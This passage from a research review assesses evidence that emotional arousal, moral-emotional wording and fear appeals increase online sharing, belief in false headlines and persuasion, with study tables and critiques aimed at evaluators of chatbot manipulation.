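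Because retweets are counts, the study reported incidence rate ratios (IRRs). An IRR is the factor by which an expected count changes when a predictor rises by one, which here means moving from low to high arousal. The IRR for high arousal was 1.17 (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.31), so users retweeted high-arousal tweets about 17% more than low-arousal ones with the same valence. The IRR for negative valence was 0.88, a 12% reduction in retweets. Both results agree with Berger and Milkman's. The analysis also accounted for some politicians getting far more retweets than others.

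The averages for each emotion make this look less like a general effect of arousal:

| Emotion | Arousal class | Tweets | Average retweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amusement | High | 292 | 39.1 |
| Anxiety | High | 180 | 28.5 |
| Sadness | Low | 100 | 27.9 |
| Deference (or awe) | High | 341 | 27.6 |
| Anger | High | 1,508 | 26.9 |
| Joy | High | 315 | 26.5 |
| Contentment | Low | 322 | 24.1 |
| Gratitude | Low | 156 | 23.6 |

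Amusing tweets averaged far more retweets than tweets expressing any other emotion. High-arousal tweets averaged 28.4 retweets and low-arousal tweets 24.6, but excluding the amusing tweets lowers the high-arousal average to 27.1, which removes about a third of the gap. Sad tweets averaged slightly more retweets than angry ones, but with only 100 sad tweets, their average could easily be off by eight in either direction, so this does not show that sad tweets are shared more. These averages still don't show the contrast between anger and sadness that was central to the *New York Times* study, though they do not adjust for which politician wrote each tweet. Pivecka and colleagues cite another study that did find this contrast on Twitter, where users shared angry tweets about cancer more than sad ones.

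Arousal, valence and the control variables together explained only about 3% of the variance in retweets. Adding which politician wrote the tweet and who rated it to the model raised this to 38%.

A much larger study found a different ranking. *Emotions in Online Content Diffusion* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) followed 387,486 articles on WeChat, China's largest social network, as more than six million people shared them. WeChat records whom each person got an article from, so the researchers could reconstruct its whole path, whereas the *New York Times* list only shows which articles readers e-mailed most. They measured expressed emotion with a Chinese lexicon. The later, published version reports that articles expressing more anxiety, love or surprise reached more people, while those expressing more anger, sadness or joy reached fewer.

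The results for anxiety and sadness match those from the *New York Times*, but the result for anger is the reverse. Anger and anxiety are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so no theory that uses only valence and arousal can explain why one helps an article spread and the other hinders it. Yu and colleagues take this as a reason to study specific emotions instead. Differences between the countries or platforms might also explain the reversal. The summary of the 2020 version reports clear effects only for anxiety, love and sadness, so the result for anger may depend on the analysis.

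The WeChat data also suggest another explanation for why sad articles travelled through fewer successive shares. People passed them mainly to direct contacts, and less often to acquaintances they knew only from group chats. In the 2020 analysis, this completely accounted for the difference. People may keep sad news among close friends because it feels private, however aroused they are. This is another mediation analysis, so it can't prove the cause, but it fits the finding that people prefer to tell friends about upsetting stories.

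### Sharing advertisements

The facial-expression study described earlier, *Do Facial Expressions Predict Ad Sharing?*, comes closer to measuring viewers' own reactions. Webcams recorded 2,106 people in five countries as each watched ten advertisements from a set of 230. The viewers also rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to share each advertisement. Jonah Berger is one of the study's two authors, so the study is not an independent check on his earlier work.

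Only smiling had a sizeable link with sharing. Under the model, someone who smiled throughout an advertisement would rate their willingness to share it 1.45 points higher than someone who never smiled. For wrinkled noses, the difference was 0.22 points, which only just reached statistical significance, and viewers wrinkled their noses in fewer than 1 in 200 video frames. For downturned mouths, a sign of sadness, the rating was 0.17 points lower. The arousal account predicts both the positive link for smiling and the negative link for sadness, but people smile when they are content as well as when they are excited, so the result could mean that people share advertisements they enjoy. That is less likely because the same pattern remained after the researchers controlled for how much viewers liked each advertisement, but they had no measure of arousal.

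### Combining the studies

There seems to be no meta-analysis of arousal and sharing specifically. The closest, *Are Emotion-Expressing Messages More Shared on Social Media?* (Chen, Yan and Leach, 2022), combined 19 studies of messages about health and crises. Messages that expressed more emotion were shared more, but the average correlation was 0.09, so emotion accounted for less than 1% of the variation in sharing (0.09² ≈ 0.008).

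Even 0.09 may be too high. Chen and colleagues found signs of publication bias, which means studies with weak results had probably gone unpublished. The estimate also depended heavily on how researchers chose their messages. It was 0.21 when they picked messages non-randomly, for example by taking the top 100 posts, and only 0.035 when they analysed every message they retrieved. Positive messages had a stronger link with sharing (0.12) than negative ones (0.04).

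None of this evidence separates high arousal from low. Sad and angry messages both counted as emotional, and when a study reported several emotions separately, Chen and colleagues chose one at random. The correlation therefore supports the broader idea that people share emotional messages slightly more. Brady and co-authors (2025) have since combined 27 studies, but those studies looked at moral-emotional words, which carry both moral judgement and emotion.

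### Which version of the claim survives?

The table compares the original jogging experiment with the later tests. Most of them inferred arousal from a text's wording or an emotion's name.

| Study | Type of arousal | Outcome | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berger, jogging | Incidental | E-mailing an article | 40 students | 75% after jogging, 33% after sitting |
| Prowten and colleagues, smaller study | Incidental | Willingness to share on social media | 111 students | No effect found |
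| Prowten and colleagues, larger study | Incidental | Willingness to share on social media | 160 students | No effect found |
| *Individual choose-to-transmit decisions*, Studies 1a and 1b | Predicted, mixed with valence | Choosing a story to pass on | US residents | Positive, low-arousal stories preferred |
| Retelling with palm electrodes | Evoked (skin conductance) | Details surviving | 36 people | Negative estimate, but consistent with no effect |
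| Acerbi, retelling | Not measured (threat, disgust) | Details surviving | 1,080 people | Threat helped, disgust did not |
| Acerbi, sharing | Not measured (threat, disgust) | Willingness to share | 1,200 people | Neither helped |
| Robertson and colleagues | Inferred from emotion words | Clicks | 53,699 headlines | Sadness up, fear and joy down, anger unclear |
| Pivecka and colleagues | Predicted from rated emotion | Retweets | 3,214 rated tweets | 17% more for high arousal |
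| *Emotions in Online Content Diffusion* | Inferred from expressed emotion | Spread on WeChat | 387,486 articles | Anxiety, love and surprise up; anger, sadness and joy down |
| *Do Facial Expressions Predict Ad Sharing?* | Inferred from viewers' faces | Willingness to share | 2,106 viewers, 230 advertisements | Smiles and wrinkled noses up, downturned mouths down |
| Chen and colleagues | Not separated from other emotion | Shares or willingness to share | 19 studies | Correlation of 0.09 |

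Little evidence now supports the strong claim that arousal from any source makes people share. The evidence is better for a weaker claim, that people share content somewhat more when it expresses certain emotions or seems likely to evoke them, and several of those emotions are high in arousal. The most consistent evidence for it is that sadness was associated with less sharing in the newspaper, WeChat and advertising studies, though not clearly on Austrian Twitter. Anxiety was associated with more sharing in the newspaper and WeChat data, but Acerbi's threatening story had no advantage. Amusement went with more sharing in Berger and Milkman's experiment and among the Austrian tweets. Results for anger vary the most, even though it had the largest coefficient of any emotion in the newspaper study and is the emotion people most often associate with manipulative posts.

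A third possibility is that a reader who is more aroused by a message is more likely to share it. None of these studies tested this by recording readers' bodily arousal and then observing what the same readers shared. Researchers paired palm electrodes with a memory task, and webcams with a question about willingness to share. A proper test would need a few hundred people, messages that vary independently in arousal and valence, and a working share button. For now, the evidence on sharing mostly concerns emotions that raters or dictionaries can identify from the text alone, so it gives evaluators little reason to measure readers' arousal as well.

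## Do moral and emotional words make messages spread?

Political messages that contain moral-emotional words, such as "hate", "evil" and "shame", spread somewhat further on average. The best current estimate is 12 or 13% more shares per moral-emotional word. But the effect disappears or reverses for some topics, and it is unclear whether readers' arousal contributes to it.

### Counting words in half a million tweets

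The claim comes from Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), who named the effect "moral contagion" in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*. They collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and counted three kinds of word in each tweet using two existing dictionaries, one of moral words and one of emotional words. The 159 words in both dictionaries, such as "hate", counted as moral-emotional. Another 329, such as "duty", were only moral, and 819, such as "fear", were only emotional.

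Most tweets get no retweets and a few get a great many, so Brady and colleagues used negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary this much. The model has this form:

ln(expected retweets) = α + β₁ × moral words + β₂ × emotional words + β₃ × moral-emotional words + controls

The controls included the author's number of followers, whether Twitter had verified the account, and whether the tweet contained a link, picture or video. The incidence rate ratio (IRR) for moral-emotional words is exp(β₃). If β₃ is 0.18, the IRR is 1.20, so a tweet that would otherwise get 10 retweets should get 12 with one such word. Each additional word multiplies the expected count by 1.20 again, so the tweet should get 14.4 retweets with two words and 17.3 with three.

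| Topic | Tweets | Moral-emotional words | Only emotional words | Only moral words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 102,328 | 1.19 | 1.00 (not significant) | 0.98 (not significant) |
| Same-sex marriage | 47,373 | 1.17 | 1.15 | 0.99 (not significant) |
| Climate change | 413,611 | 1.24 | 1.08 | 1.04 |

The average IRR for moral-emotional words was 1.20, which is the source of the often-quoted figure of 20% per word.

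Results varied widely around that average, depending on the topic and whether the words were positive or negative. In tweets about same-sex marriage, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92% more retweets and each negative one with 13% fewer. In tweets about climate change, each negative word was associated with 31% more retweets, while positive words made no clear difference. Brady and colleagues point out that most of the tweets about same-sex marriage were celebratory, with hashtags such as #lovewins, so users may have been retweeting messages whose tone suited the conversation.

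They also looked at three emotions. Sadness was associated with less retweeting on all three topics (an average IRR of 0.73), consistent with the *New York Times* study. Anger was associated with more retweeting for climate change and less for same-sex marriage, and disgust had no significant effect. Of the three, anger and disgust are the emotions that should increase retweeting under the arousal account.

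### The XYZ test

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, doubted that correlations in social media data could show that moral and emotional words make messages spread. They reran the original analysis on the original data and got the same results, then applied the method to six other collections of tweets.

Moral-emotional words were associated with more sharing in only two of the six collections of tweets, those about COVID-19 and about the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election. They were associated with less sharing in the #MeToo tweets and had no significant association with sharing in the other three collections. Burton and colleagues could add the original study's control variables for only two collections. With those controls, the COVID-19 association disappeared (incidence rate ratio 1.01), while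 the Mueller association remained (1.27).

Three of these failures are weaker evidence than they look. The Women's March collection had only 3,778 tweets, and its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a 20% increase. The Brexit collection was nearly as small. The US election collection included only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, and it is hard to tell what helps a tweet spread without comparing it to tweets that didn't. The #MeToo result is stronger counterevidence because it came from 151,035 tweets and the effect was the opposite of the one predicted.

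Burton and colleagues then tested a deliberately absurd theory, that the letters X, Y and Z make tweets contagious. They counted those letters in each tweet and put the count into the same kind of regression. They compared the models using the Akaike information criterion, which measures how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for each extra variable. The ratios below come from single-predictor models, and an asterisk marks ratios that differ significantly from 1.

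| Collection | Tweets | IRR per moral-emotional word | IRR per X, Y or Z | Better single predictor | XYZ against all three word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 172,697 | 1.19* | 1.08* | XYZ | Word counts better |
| #MeToo | 151,035 | 0.92* | 1.13* | XYZ | XYZ better |
| Mueller report | 39,068 | 1.40* | 1.12* | XYZ | XYZ better |
| 2016 US election | 8,233 | 1.02 | 1.01* | XYZ | Word counts better |
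| Brexit | 5,660 | 0.81 | 1.00 | Moral-emotional words | Word counts better |
| Women's March | 3,778 | 0.90 | 0.89* | XYZ | Word counts better |

Counts of the letters X, Y and Z predicted sharing better than moral-emotional words alone in five of the six collections, although in the Women's March tweets, more of these letters predicted less sharing. The full model, which also counts purely moral and purely emotional words, predicted sharing better than the letters in four of the six. This supports the original study more than Burton and colleagues' abstract suggests when it says the moral contagion model "performs no better" than XYZ. But it is weak evidence for moral-emotional words in particular, because they had no significant effect in three of those four collections. In those three, most of the full model's predictive power must have come from the other two counts.

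The letters plausibly predict sharing because a longer tweet has room for more of every letter, and for more moral-emotional words. Length was not among the controls that Burton and colleagues list for the original study. The letter Y is also common, in words such as "you" and "they", while many tweets contain no moral-emotional word at all, and a predictor that varies more has more chance to improve a model's fit. The better fit of XYZ therefore doesn't prove that moral-emotional words have no effect, but it does show that a statistically significant IRR is easy to get from a hundred thousand tweets and is not, by itself, much evidence of a cause. Burton and colleagues mention an earlier public health example, in which standard regressions on friendship data made acne, headaches and even height look contagious.

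### Running every defensible analysis

Researchers analyzing a collection of tweets must make many choices, such as whether to control for length or hashtags, and whether to exclude the ten most retweeted tweets in case a few celebrities are driving the result. Outliers are harder to handle here than in a reaction-time experiment, where a response ten times slower than average probably means that the participant wasn't paying attention. A post with 100,000 retweets is just what researchers of virality want to explain, so it isn't obvious whether to exclude it or let it determine the result.

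Specification curve analysis deals with this by running every reasonable version of an analysis and plotting the results in order of size. If nearly every version gives a similar answer, the finding doesn't depend on the researcher's choices. Burton and colleagues used this method on their three largest collections. For COVID-19 and the Mueller report, four rules about outliers and ten sets of control variables gave 40 versions for each predictor. The #MeToo data lacked some variables, which left 28 versions.

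| Collection | Median effect of moral-emotional words (IRR) | Median effect of X, Y and Z (IRR) |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| Mueller report | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| #MeToo | 0.98 | 1.04 |

Burton and colleagues report these medians as regression coefficients, converted here to IRRs. Moral-emotional words had a positive effect, a negative effect or none, depending on the collection and the version, while the effect of the letters was, if anything, more consistent.

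In the COVID-19 row, the median version gives the same 20% as the original study, but the version with the original study's own controls gives 1%. A specification curve can't show which of those is right. It gives a version that ignores the author's followers the same weight as one that adjusts for them, though the second is surely better. A median over good and bad models is not an estimate of the truth, so I would put more weight on the spread of the results than on the median.

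### The replication and the meta-analysis

Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, preregistered their analysis and repeated the 2017 method on 849,266 new messages. The IRR was 1.15, a little below the original 1.20. The effect also appeared when the messages were rated with GPT-3.5, an older language model, instead of the dictionary. Hendrix (2021), in *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter*, reported on an early version of the study and listed the topics, which included Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court hearings, the death of George Floyd and pandemic masks.

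The same paper combines 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages. Sources give two pooled estimates, which differ too little to affect the conclusion. The abstract on Brady's university page gives an IRR of 1.12 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.19), while the FLoRA Replication Atlas, a database of replication attempts, quotes 1.13 (1.06 to 1.20) from the journal's abstract. The 2021 preprint also gives 1.12, so 1.13 is probably the published figure.

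The meta-analysis makes the original finding hard to dismiss as a fluke or a product of convenient analytical choices. It also suggests that the first estimate was too high, as first estimates often are. The range of effects across topics is much wider than the confidence interval, which describes only uncertainty about the average effect.

Pooling studies does not remove the problem that their data are correlational. If longer or angrier-looking tweets spread for some other reason, combining 27 studies that share this confounder will give a precise but biased estimate of the words' effect. The XYZ effect would also survive pooling, since the plain average of its six ratios is 1.04. Preregistration stops researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the results, but it can't remove a confounder either.

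In *Social Identity Shapes Antecedents and Functional Outcomes of Moral Emotion Expression* (2025), Brady and Van Bavel report five preregistered experiments with 2,498 people, in which adding moral-emotional expressions to political messages made participants more willing to share them. This is the best reply to Burton and colleagues, who had asked for controlled experiments. It shows that wording can affect what people say they would share, but not whether wording accounts for the whole 12 or 13% on real platforms.

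In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, a research note on work in progress, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) used a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, to label the moral content of all nine earlier collections. They found significant positive effects in seven, with IRRs as high as 3.73, and conclude that dictionary-based measures had understated the effect.

There are three reasons to be cautious about the tripled effect. The language model agreed with human labels on 72% of tweets and the dictionaries did so on 68 to 70%, a gain too small to explain a tripling. The dictionary figures that Cheng and colleagues use for comparison also appear to mix two predictors. Those for the three original topics match the 2017 results for purely moral words, while most of the others match Burton and colleagues' results for moral-emotional words. And if the model's label covers a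 whole tweet, its IRR compares a moral tweet with a non-moral one, which is a bigger difference than one added word.

### Differences between topics, users and platforms

On Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, the effect varied considerably with the type of event. Li, Wang and Cao (2025), in *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, analysed 189,872 posts about 105 events. Moral-emotional words were associated with more reposts when the event concerned misconduct by police or other front-line officials (incidence rate ratio 1.34), only slightly more when it concerned education policy (1.04), and fewer when it concerned gender-based violence (0.84).

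Li and colleagues adjusted for length, so these ratios are for each moral-emotional word per 100 characters. One such word in a post of about 50 characters counts as two units, which for official misconduct predicts about 80% more reposts (1.34² ≈ 1.80). In a post of about 200 characters, the same word counts as half a unit and predicts about 16% more.

Li and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that people share moral outrage more readily when they can blame a particular person. That is plausible, but they assigned each topic a type of blame instead of asking readers whom they blamed, and three topics can differ in many other ways, including how strictly moderators treat them. The education result is also fragile, because a minority of more active accounts produced the apparent increase. Among users who posted only once, the IRR was about 0.97.

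The effect also depends on who is posting. Among the posts about official misconduct, reposts rose steeply with moral-emotional language when the poster was an ordinary user, but hardly changed when it was a verified account, many of which belong to institutions. Li and colleagues suggest that readers expect a neutral tone from institutions and trust them less without it.

On YouTube, engagement varied with the kind of moral emotion expressed. Park, Bin and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention*, trained a model to recognise moral emotions in the titles and thumbnails of 397,897 videos from Korean and American news channels. Condemnation of others went with more views, likes and comments in both countries. Praise and suffering mostly went with less engagement, although Korean videos about suffering got more views.

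| Engagement | IRR for condemnation, Korea | IRR for condemnation, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 1.04 | 1.94 |
| Likes | 1.16 | 2.28 |
| Comments | 1.73 | 3.04 |

The American figures look large because they compare a video with an estimated 0% probability of containing condemnation to one with an estimated 100%. A more typical difference of 10 percentage points would go with about 12% more comments. The analysis also controlled for channel, length and date but not for topic, which is a serious confounder. The most condemning American videos were about topics such as Donald Trump's hush-money trial, which would probably have drawn comments under any title.

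Yuan and Chang (2025), in *Motivation, Attention, and Visual Platform Design*, compared about two million TikToks with 1.1 million Instagram posts from the 2024 US election. On TikTok, moralised videos about abortion and immigration drew many views relative to how few people posted them, while on Instagram economic posts did better. The platforms have different audiences and recommendation algorithms, and the comparison can't separate their effects. The results show that attention to moralised subjects depends on the platform. They don't show whether moral wording attracts attention, because Yuan and Chang measured views by topic and did not estimate the effect of an extra moral word.

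Estimates for news organisations on Facebook and Twitter are steadier. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden found that each moral-emotional word in a news outlet's post was associated with 10 to 17% more shares. Yuan and Chang note that the same study linked each word referring to the opposing political group with 67% more shares. Referring to the opposing group may increase sharing more than moral-emotional language does.

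### Is arousal behind the effect?

The 2017 word lists don't separate arousing words from calm ones. "Fear" names a high-arousal emotion but counts as purely emotional, while the gentler "compassion" counts as moral-emotional. If arousal were the main reason messages spread, purely emotional words should have done about as well as moral-emotional ones. They did in messages about same-sex marriage, but they had a much smaller effect in messages about climate change and none in messages about gun control.

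Group loyalty fits some of the evidence better than arousal does. In the 2017 data, moral-emotional words helped tweets spread more among users on the author's own political side than among opponents, by about 20% for gun control and 34% for climate change. The difference for same-sex marriage was not significant. An opponent might be at least as aroused by a hostile tweet and still not share it. In the later experiments, strong partisans were the most eager to share moral-emotional messages, and other people saw those who shared them as more committed to their party but less open-minded. Sharing such a message shows friends which side one is on, which is a reason to share it even when calm. Still, when Brady and Van Bavel briefly reminded participants of their political identity, the effect on sharing was mixed, so loyalty is not a proven cause either.

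Li and colleagues attribute the increase in reposts to arousal, mainly because fear-related moral words were associated with 31% more reposts about gender-based violence, while sadness-related ones were not associated with an increase. But they had to leave out anger, the most important high-arousal emotion, because too few posts contained it. Words of moral approval were also associated with more reposts, even though approval is not especially arousing.

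The link with persuasion is even weaker. Dolan (2025), in *Moral outrage spreads petitions online*, describes an analysis of more than a million posts linking to Change.org petitions. Outrage helped the petitions spread but didn't always bring more signatures. *The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals* (2026), a meta-analysis, describes the evidence that moral appeals change behaviour as mixed. Rathje and Van Bavel, in a review of the psychology of virality, also note that widely shared content is often not widely liked.

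This literature gives evaluators a simple way to count one kind of expressed emotion. The count of moral-emotional words in a chatbot's replies could be part of a measure of propensity, alongside other manipulative cues. It would be a poor substitute for measuring evoked arousal. A reader who visits his mother every day may shrug off "You should feel shame for neglecting your mother," even though it contains a moral-emotional word. Someone who hasn't called in months could be upset by "Your mother keeps asking when you're coming," which has no such words.

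## Does arousal make people reason less, or easier to persuade?

Arousal sometimes weakens reasoning, but the evidence is too mixed to treat a reader's arousal as a sign that a message has bypassed their judgment. In an early experiment, people who had exercised responded less to the quality of an advertisement's arguments. Research on caffeine, which also raises arousal, suggests the opposite effect. Emotional wording makes fallacies somewhat harder to recognise but hardly makes fallacious arguments more convincing.

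Someone who reasons less carefully may be no easier to persuade on average, because they may respond more to bad arguments and less to good ones.

### Two routes to persuasion

Most research on this question starts from the Elaboration Likelihood Model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in the 1980s. People who are willing and able to think about a message's arguments, which the model calls "elaboration", take the central route and change their minds if the arguments are good. People who are tired, distracted or uninterested take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as the speaker's fame. For example, a shopper on the central route might compare the running costs of two fridges, while one on the peripheral route might buy the fridge that a celebrity recommends.

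Attitudes that change through the central route tend to be more stable, as Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) explain in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They also describe Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, which makes a similar distinction. Psychologists call both of them dual-process models.

Arousal could affect this process in several ways. A pounding heart and worried thoughts could take up attention and leave less for the arguments, which is the effect the second claim in the chain requires. But a frightened person may also think harder because more is at stake. The feeling itself may also act as a cue, as when someone takes their own excitement as evidence that an investment is sound. The model allows for all of these effects, so only experiments can show which dominates.

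People can also take the peripheral route without being manipulated. A patient who follows a cardiologist's advice without reading the clinical trials is sensibly relying on a cue, the cardiologist's expertise. Even if arousal reliably pushed people onto the peripheral route, an evaluator who detected arousal could conclude only that they had examined the arguments less.

### Crossing strong and weak arguments with arousal

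Researchers can't directly observe how carefully people think about a message (elaboration), so they infer it from how much argument quality affects persuasion. All participants read a message with the same conclusion, but half get strong arguments and half get weak ones. Within each half, the researchers raise some participants' arousal and leave the others calm. If arousal weakens reasoning, argument strength should make less difference to the aroused participants.

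The scores below are invented. They show average agreement with a message on a scale from 1 to 9, with three possible results for the aroused participants.

| Participants | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Effect of strength | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Aroused, if arousal weakens reasoning | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| Aroused, if arousal makes people easier to persuade | 8.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
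| Aroused, if arousal sharpens reasoning | 7.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

The test is whether the effect of argument strength changes with arousal, which statisticians call an interaction:

interaction = (strong − weak when aroused) − (strong − weak when calm)

If arousal weakens reasoning, the difference in agreement between good and bad arguments shrinks from 3.0 points to 1.0, so the interaction is 1.0 − 3.0 = −2.0, while average agreement stays at 5.5. If arousal only makes people easier to persuade, average agreement rises by a point, but the interaction is zero because people still distinguish good arguments from bad ones as well as before.

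Agreement with weak arguments rises from 4.0 to 5.0 in both cases. Researchers who test only weak arguments therefore can't tell whether arousal has damaged people's reasoning or just made them more likely to agree with any argument. Much of the research on emotion and misinformation has this problem.

Interactions are also hard to detect. Suppose each of the four groups has 20 people and individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the interaction is 2 × √(4/20), or about 0.9 points. Even an interaction of −2.0 points would fail to reach statistical significance about four times in ten.

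### Exercise and caffeine

David Sanbonmatsu and Frank Kardes ran this kind of test in *The Effects of Physiological Arousal on Information Processing and Persuasion* (1988). They used exercise to vary arousal and showed people an advertisement with strong or weak arguments and either a celebrity or an unknown endorser. Argument strength had more influence on moderately aroused people, and the celebrity had more influence on highly aroused people. The dual-process account predicts this result if arousal uses up attention.

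Baron, Inman and colleagues cited this result and two other early studies as support for the idea that emotion leads people to process messages superficially. They also distinguished emotions, which usually involve physiological arousal, from moods, which often don't. Many persuasion experiments put people in a good or bad mood, so they may provide little evidence about arousal.

There seems to be no direct replication of the 1988 experiment, and later consumer research suggests that the effect of arousal is more complicated. Arousal may make people concentrate on the most informative cues and neglect the rest, and it may also weaken the influence of any cue that takes effort to process. A strong argument is often both informative and demanding, so arousal could increase or reduce its influence. A celebrity's face takes no effort to process but is rarely informative. If both are true, a highly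 aroused reader might rely on a celebrity when the arguments are complicated, but not when a simple and decisive fact is available.

Caffeine seems to have the opposite effect from exercise, since experiments suggest it makes people process persuasive messages more systematically. Exercise may tire or distract people as well as arouse them, while caffeine mostly makes them alert, so arousal alone may not explain the 1988 exercise result. Another possibility is that moderate arousal helps people think and high arousal makes it harder.

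The timing of the questions may matter too. According to *The Implications of Arousal Effects for the Study of Affect and Memory*, high arousal helps people detect information and store it for the long term, but may make that information harder to retrieve for up to about 30 minutes. If researchers question people right after an arousing message, those people might therefore seem to have absorbed less of it than they did.

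### Emotion and false headlines

Studies of false news use a similar test, with true and false headlines in place of strong and weak arguments. Participants rate the headlines, and the difference between the average ratings for true and false ones, called discernment, shows how well participants tell them apart.

In *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020) asked 409 Americans how strongly they felt each of 20 emotions at that moment, then had them rate the accuracy of 20 political headlines from 1 to 4. Participants who reported stronger emotions rated the false headlines as more accurate. The study's statistical model predicted a rating of 1.50 for a false headline from people with the lowest scores for negative emotion and 2.45 from those with the highest. Positive emotion was also associated with higher ratings of false headlines, but less strongly.

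People had these feelings before they saw the headlines, so the headlines did not cause them. The questionnaire did not measure arousal separately, but its "alert" item, which describes an activated state, suggests that arousal was not the whole explanation. People who felt more alert gave slightly higher ratings to both true and false headlines and were no worse at telling them apart. Feeling "scared", which combines high arousal with unpleasantness, was associated with one of the largest drops in discernment.

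Martel and colleagues then ran four experiments with 3,884 people. They told some participants to rely on emotion when judging headlines and others to rely on reason. In three of the experiments, a control group got neither instruction. The table gives average accuracy ratings, on a scale from 1 to 6, calculated from their main statistical model.

| Instruction | False headlines | True headlines | Discernment |
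|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on emotion | 2.32 | 3.53 | 1.21 |
| Neither | 2.20 | 3.51 | 1.31 |
| Rely on reason | 2.23 | 3.55 | 1.32 |

Relying on emotion raised the rating of false headlines by 0.12 points. Martel and colleagues describe this as a 10% increase in belief because the control group's rating was 1.20 points above the bottom of the scale. The change was small, and the average rating of false headlines stayed between "probably false" and "possibly false". Discernment fell by about 8%, but the instructions' overall effect on it was only marginally significant (p = 0.069).

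There are other reasons for caution. The effects appeared in the three experiments run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks, but the fourth experiment, with 1,175 people from a different platform, showed essentially no effect, perhaps because fewer of them followed the instructions. Martel and colleagues also abandoned their preregistered analysis because they came to think it was statistically flawed, so none of their reported analyses was preregistered. And people told to rely on emotion may have guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly.

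The bigger problem for the arousal account is that the instructions changed how people were supposed to judge, not how aroused they were. The two can vary separately, since a person can trust a gut feeling while calm or check a source carefully while their heart is racing.

Lühring, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Emotions in misinformation studies*, repeated the first Martel study with 422 people in Austria and 24 headlines about COVID-19. They preregistered a prediction that more aroused people would be worse at telling true headlines from false ones, and found no support for it. They also did not reproduce the general link between emotion and poor discernment, although people who felt "jittery" or "afraid" believed false headlines slightly more.

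This is only a loose replication. Lühring and colleagues asked how people had felt over the past few days, whereas the original study asked about the present moment. Their participants were mostly left-leaning and already good at the task, rating false headlines 23% accurate on average and true ones 67%.

Their arousal score is also flawed. They multiplied each person's rating of an emotion word by the word's arousal score in a lexicon, then averaged the results. Because the lexicon's scores run from 0 to 1, feeling more relaxed slightly raises a person's arousal score when it should lower it. Someone who gives every emotion a high rating, including "relaxed", would therefore count as highly aroused. The null result is evidence against a strong link between general emotionality and belief in false news, but only weak evidence about arousal.

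The emotions that headlines themselves evoke are closer to what an arousal marker would measure. In *Emotion may predict susceptibility to fake news*, Bago, Rosenzweig and colleagues found that stronger emotional responses to headlines were associated with being worse at telling true headlines from false ones, except when the emotion was anger. Getting people to regulate their emotions did not seem to help, which is surprising if emotion caused their mistakes.

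The exception for anger makes sense, because a false headline can anger people who know it is false. Lühring and colleagues found that their participants' anger at false news often went with recognising it as false. An evaluator who treated that anger as a sign of manipulation would flag readers who had reasoned correctly.

### Fear appeals

There is better evidence that emotional messages can persuade than that they damage reasoning. Much of the evidence on persuasion comes from studies of fear appeals, such as anti-smoking advertisements that show diseased lungs. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 127 papers, covering 248 samples and about 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, so an average person who saw one scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The paper found no conditions under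 which the appeals backfired.

That finding supports the idea that frightening messages are more persuasive, but not that they work by weakening reasoning. A frightening message usually contains more information than a mild one about how serious a danger is or how likely it is to affect the reader. A smoker who learns about the risk of lung cancer and decides to quit may be both frightened and reasoning well. To separate the effect of fear from the effect of the information, researchers would have to vary fear while holding the information constant, and also vary the strength of the arguments.

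Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals worked better when they told people that they could do something effective about the danger. An earlier meta-analysis, *Threatening Communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013), concluded more strictly that threats change behaviour only when people believe they can act on them. These findings suggest that fear doesn't simply stop people from thinking, but they don't prove that people examined the advice carefully, because it might have helped by calming them down.

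These studies mostly tested health messages written by people. Experiments with Google's Gemini have directly tested whether fear appeals help a chatbot persuade.

### Anxiety and the search for information

Anxiety can also make people look for more information. In *Anxiety, Enthusiasm, and the Vote* (1993), the political scientists George Marcus and Michael MacKuen found that people who felt anxious during American presidential campaigns paid more attention to the campaign, learned more and relied less on habits such as party loyalty. They argue that anxiety alerts people that something is wrong and that their usual response may not be good enough, which interrupts the automatic judgment that arousal supposedly encourages.

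Ladd and Lenz (2008), in *Reassessing the Role of Anxiety in Vote Choice*, argued that two simpler explanations fit the same voting data better. People may vote against a candidate because the candidate makes them anxious, or they may feel anxious about a candidate they already dislike. Neither explanation requires anxious voters to think harder. Even if they look for more information, they may not weigh it evenly.

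Anger is as arousing as anxiety but seems to affect thinking differently. Martel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which angry people relied more on mental shortcuts and sad people less, and other work suggesting that anxiety leads people to consider opposing views. Their own data don't show this difference between anger and anxiety, since people who felt "hostile" and people who felt "nervous" both believed more false headlines. But if the two emotions do have opposite effects in some settings, measuring arousal alone isn't enough to tell which effect a message is having.

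### Changing the tone and keeping the argument

Language models make it easier to study emotional wording because they can rewrite an argument in a different tone while keeping most of its content. Two recent studies used them this way and reached conclusions that appear to conflict.

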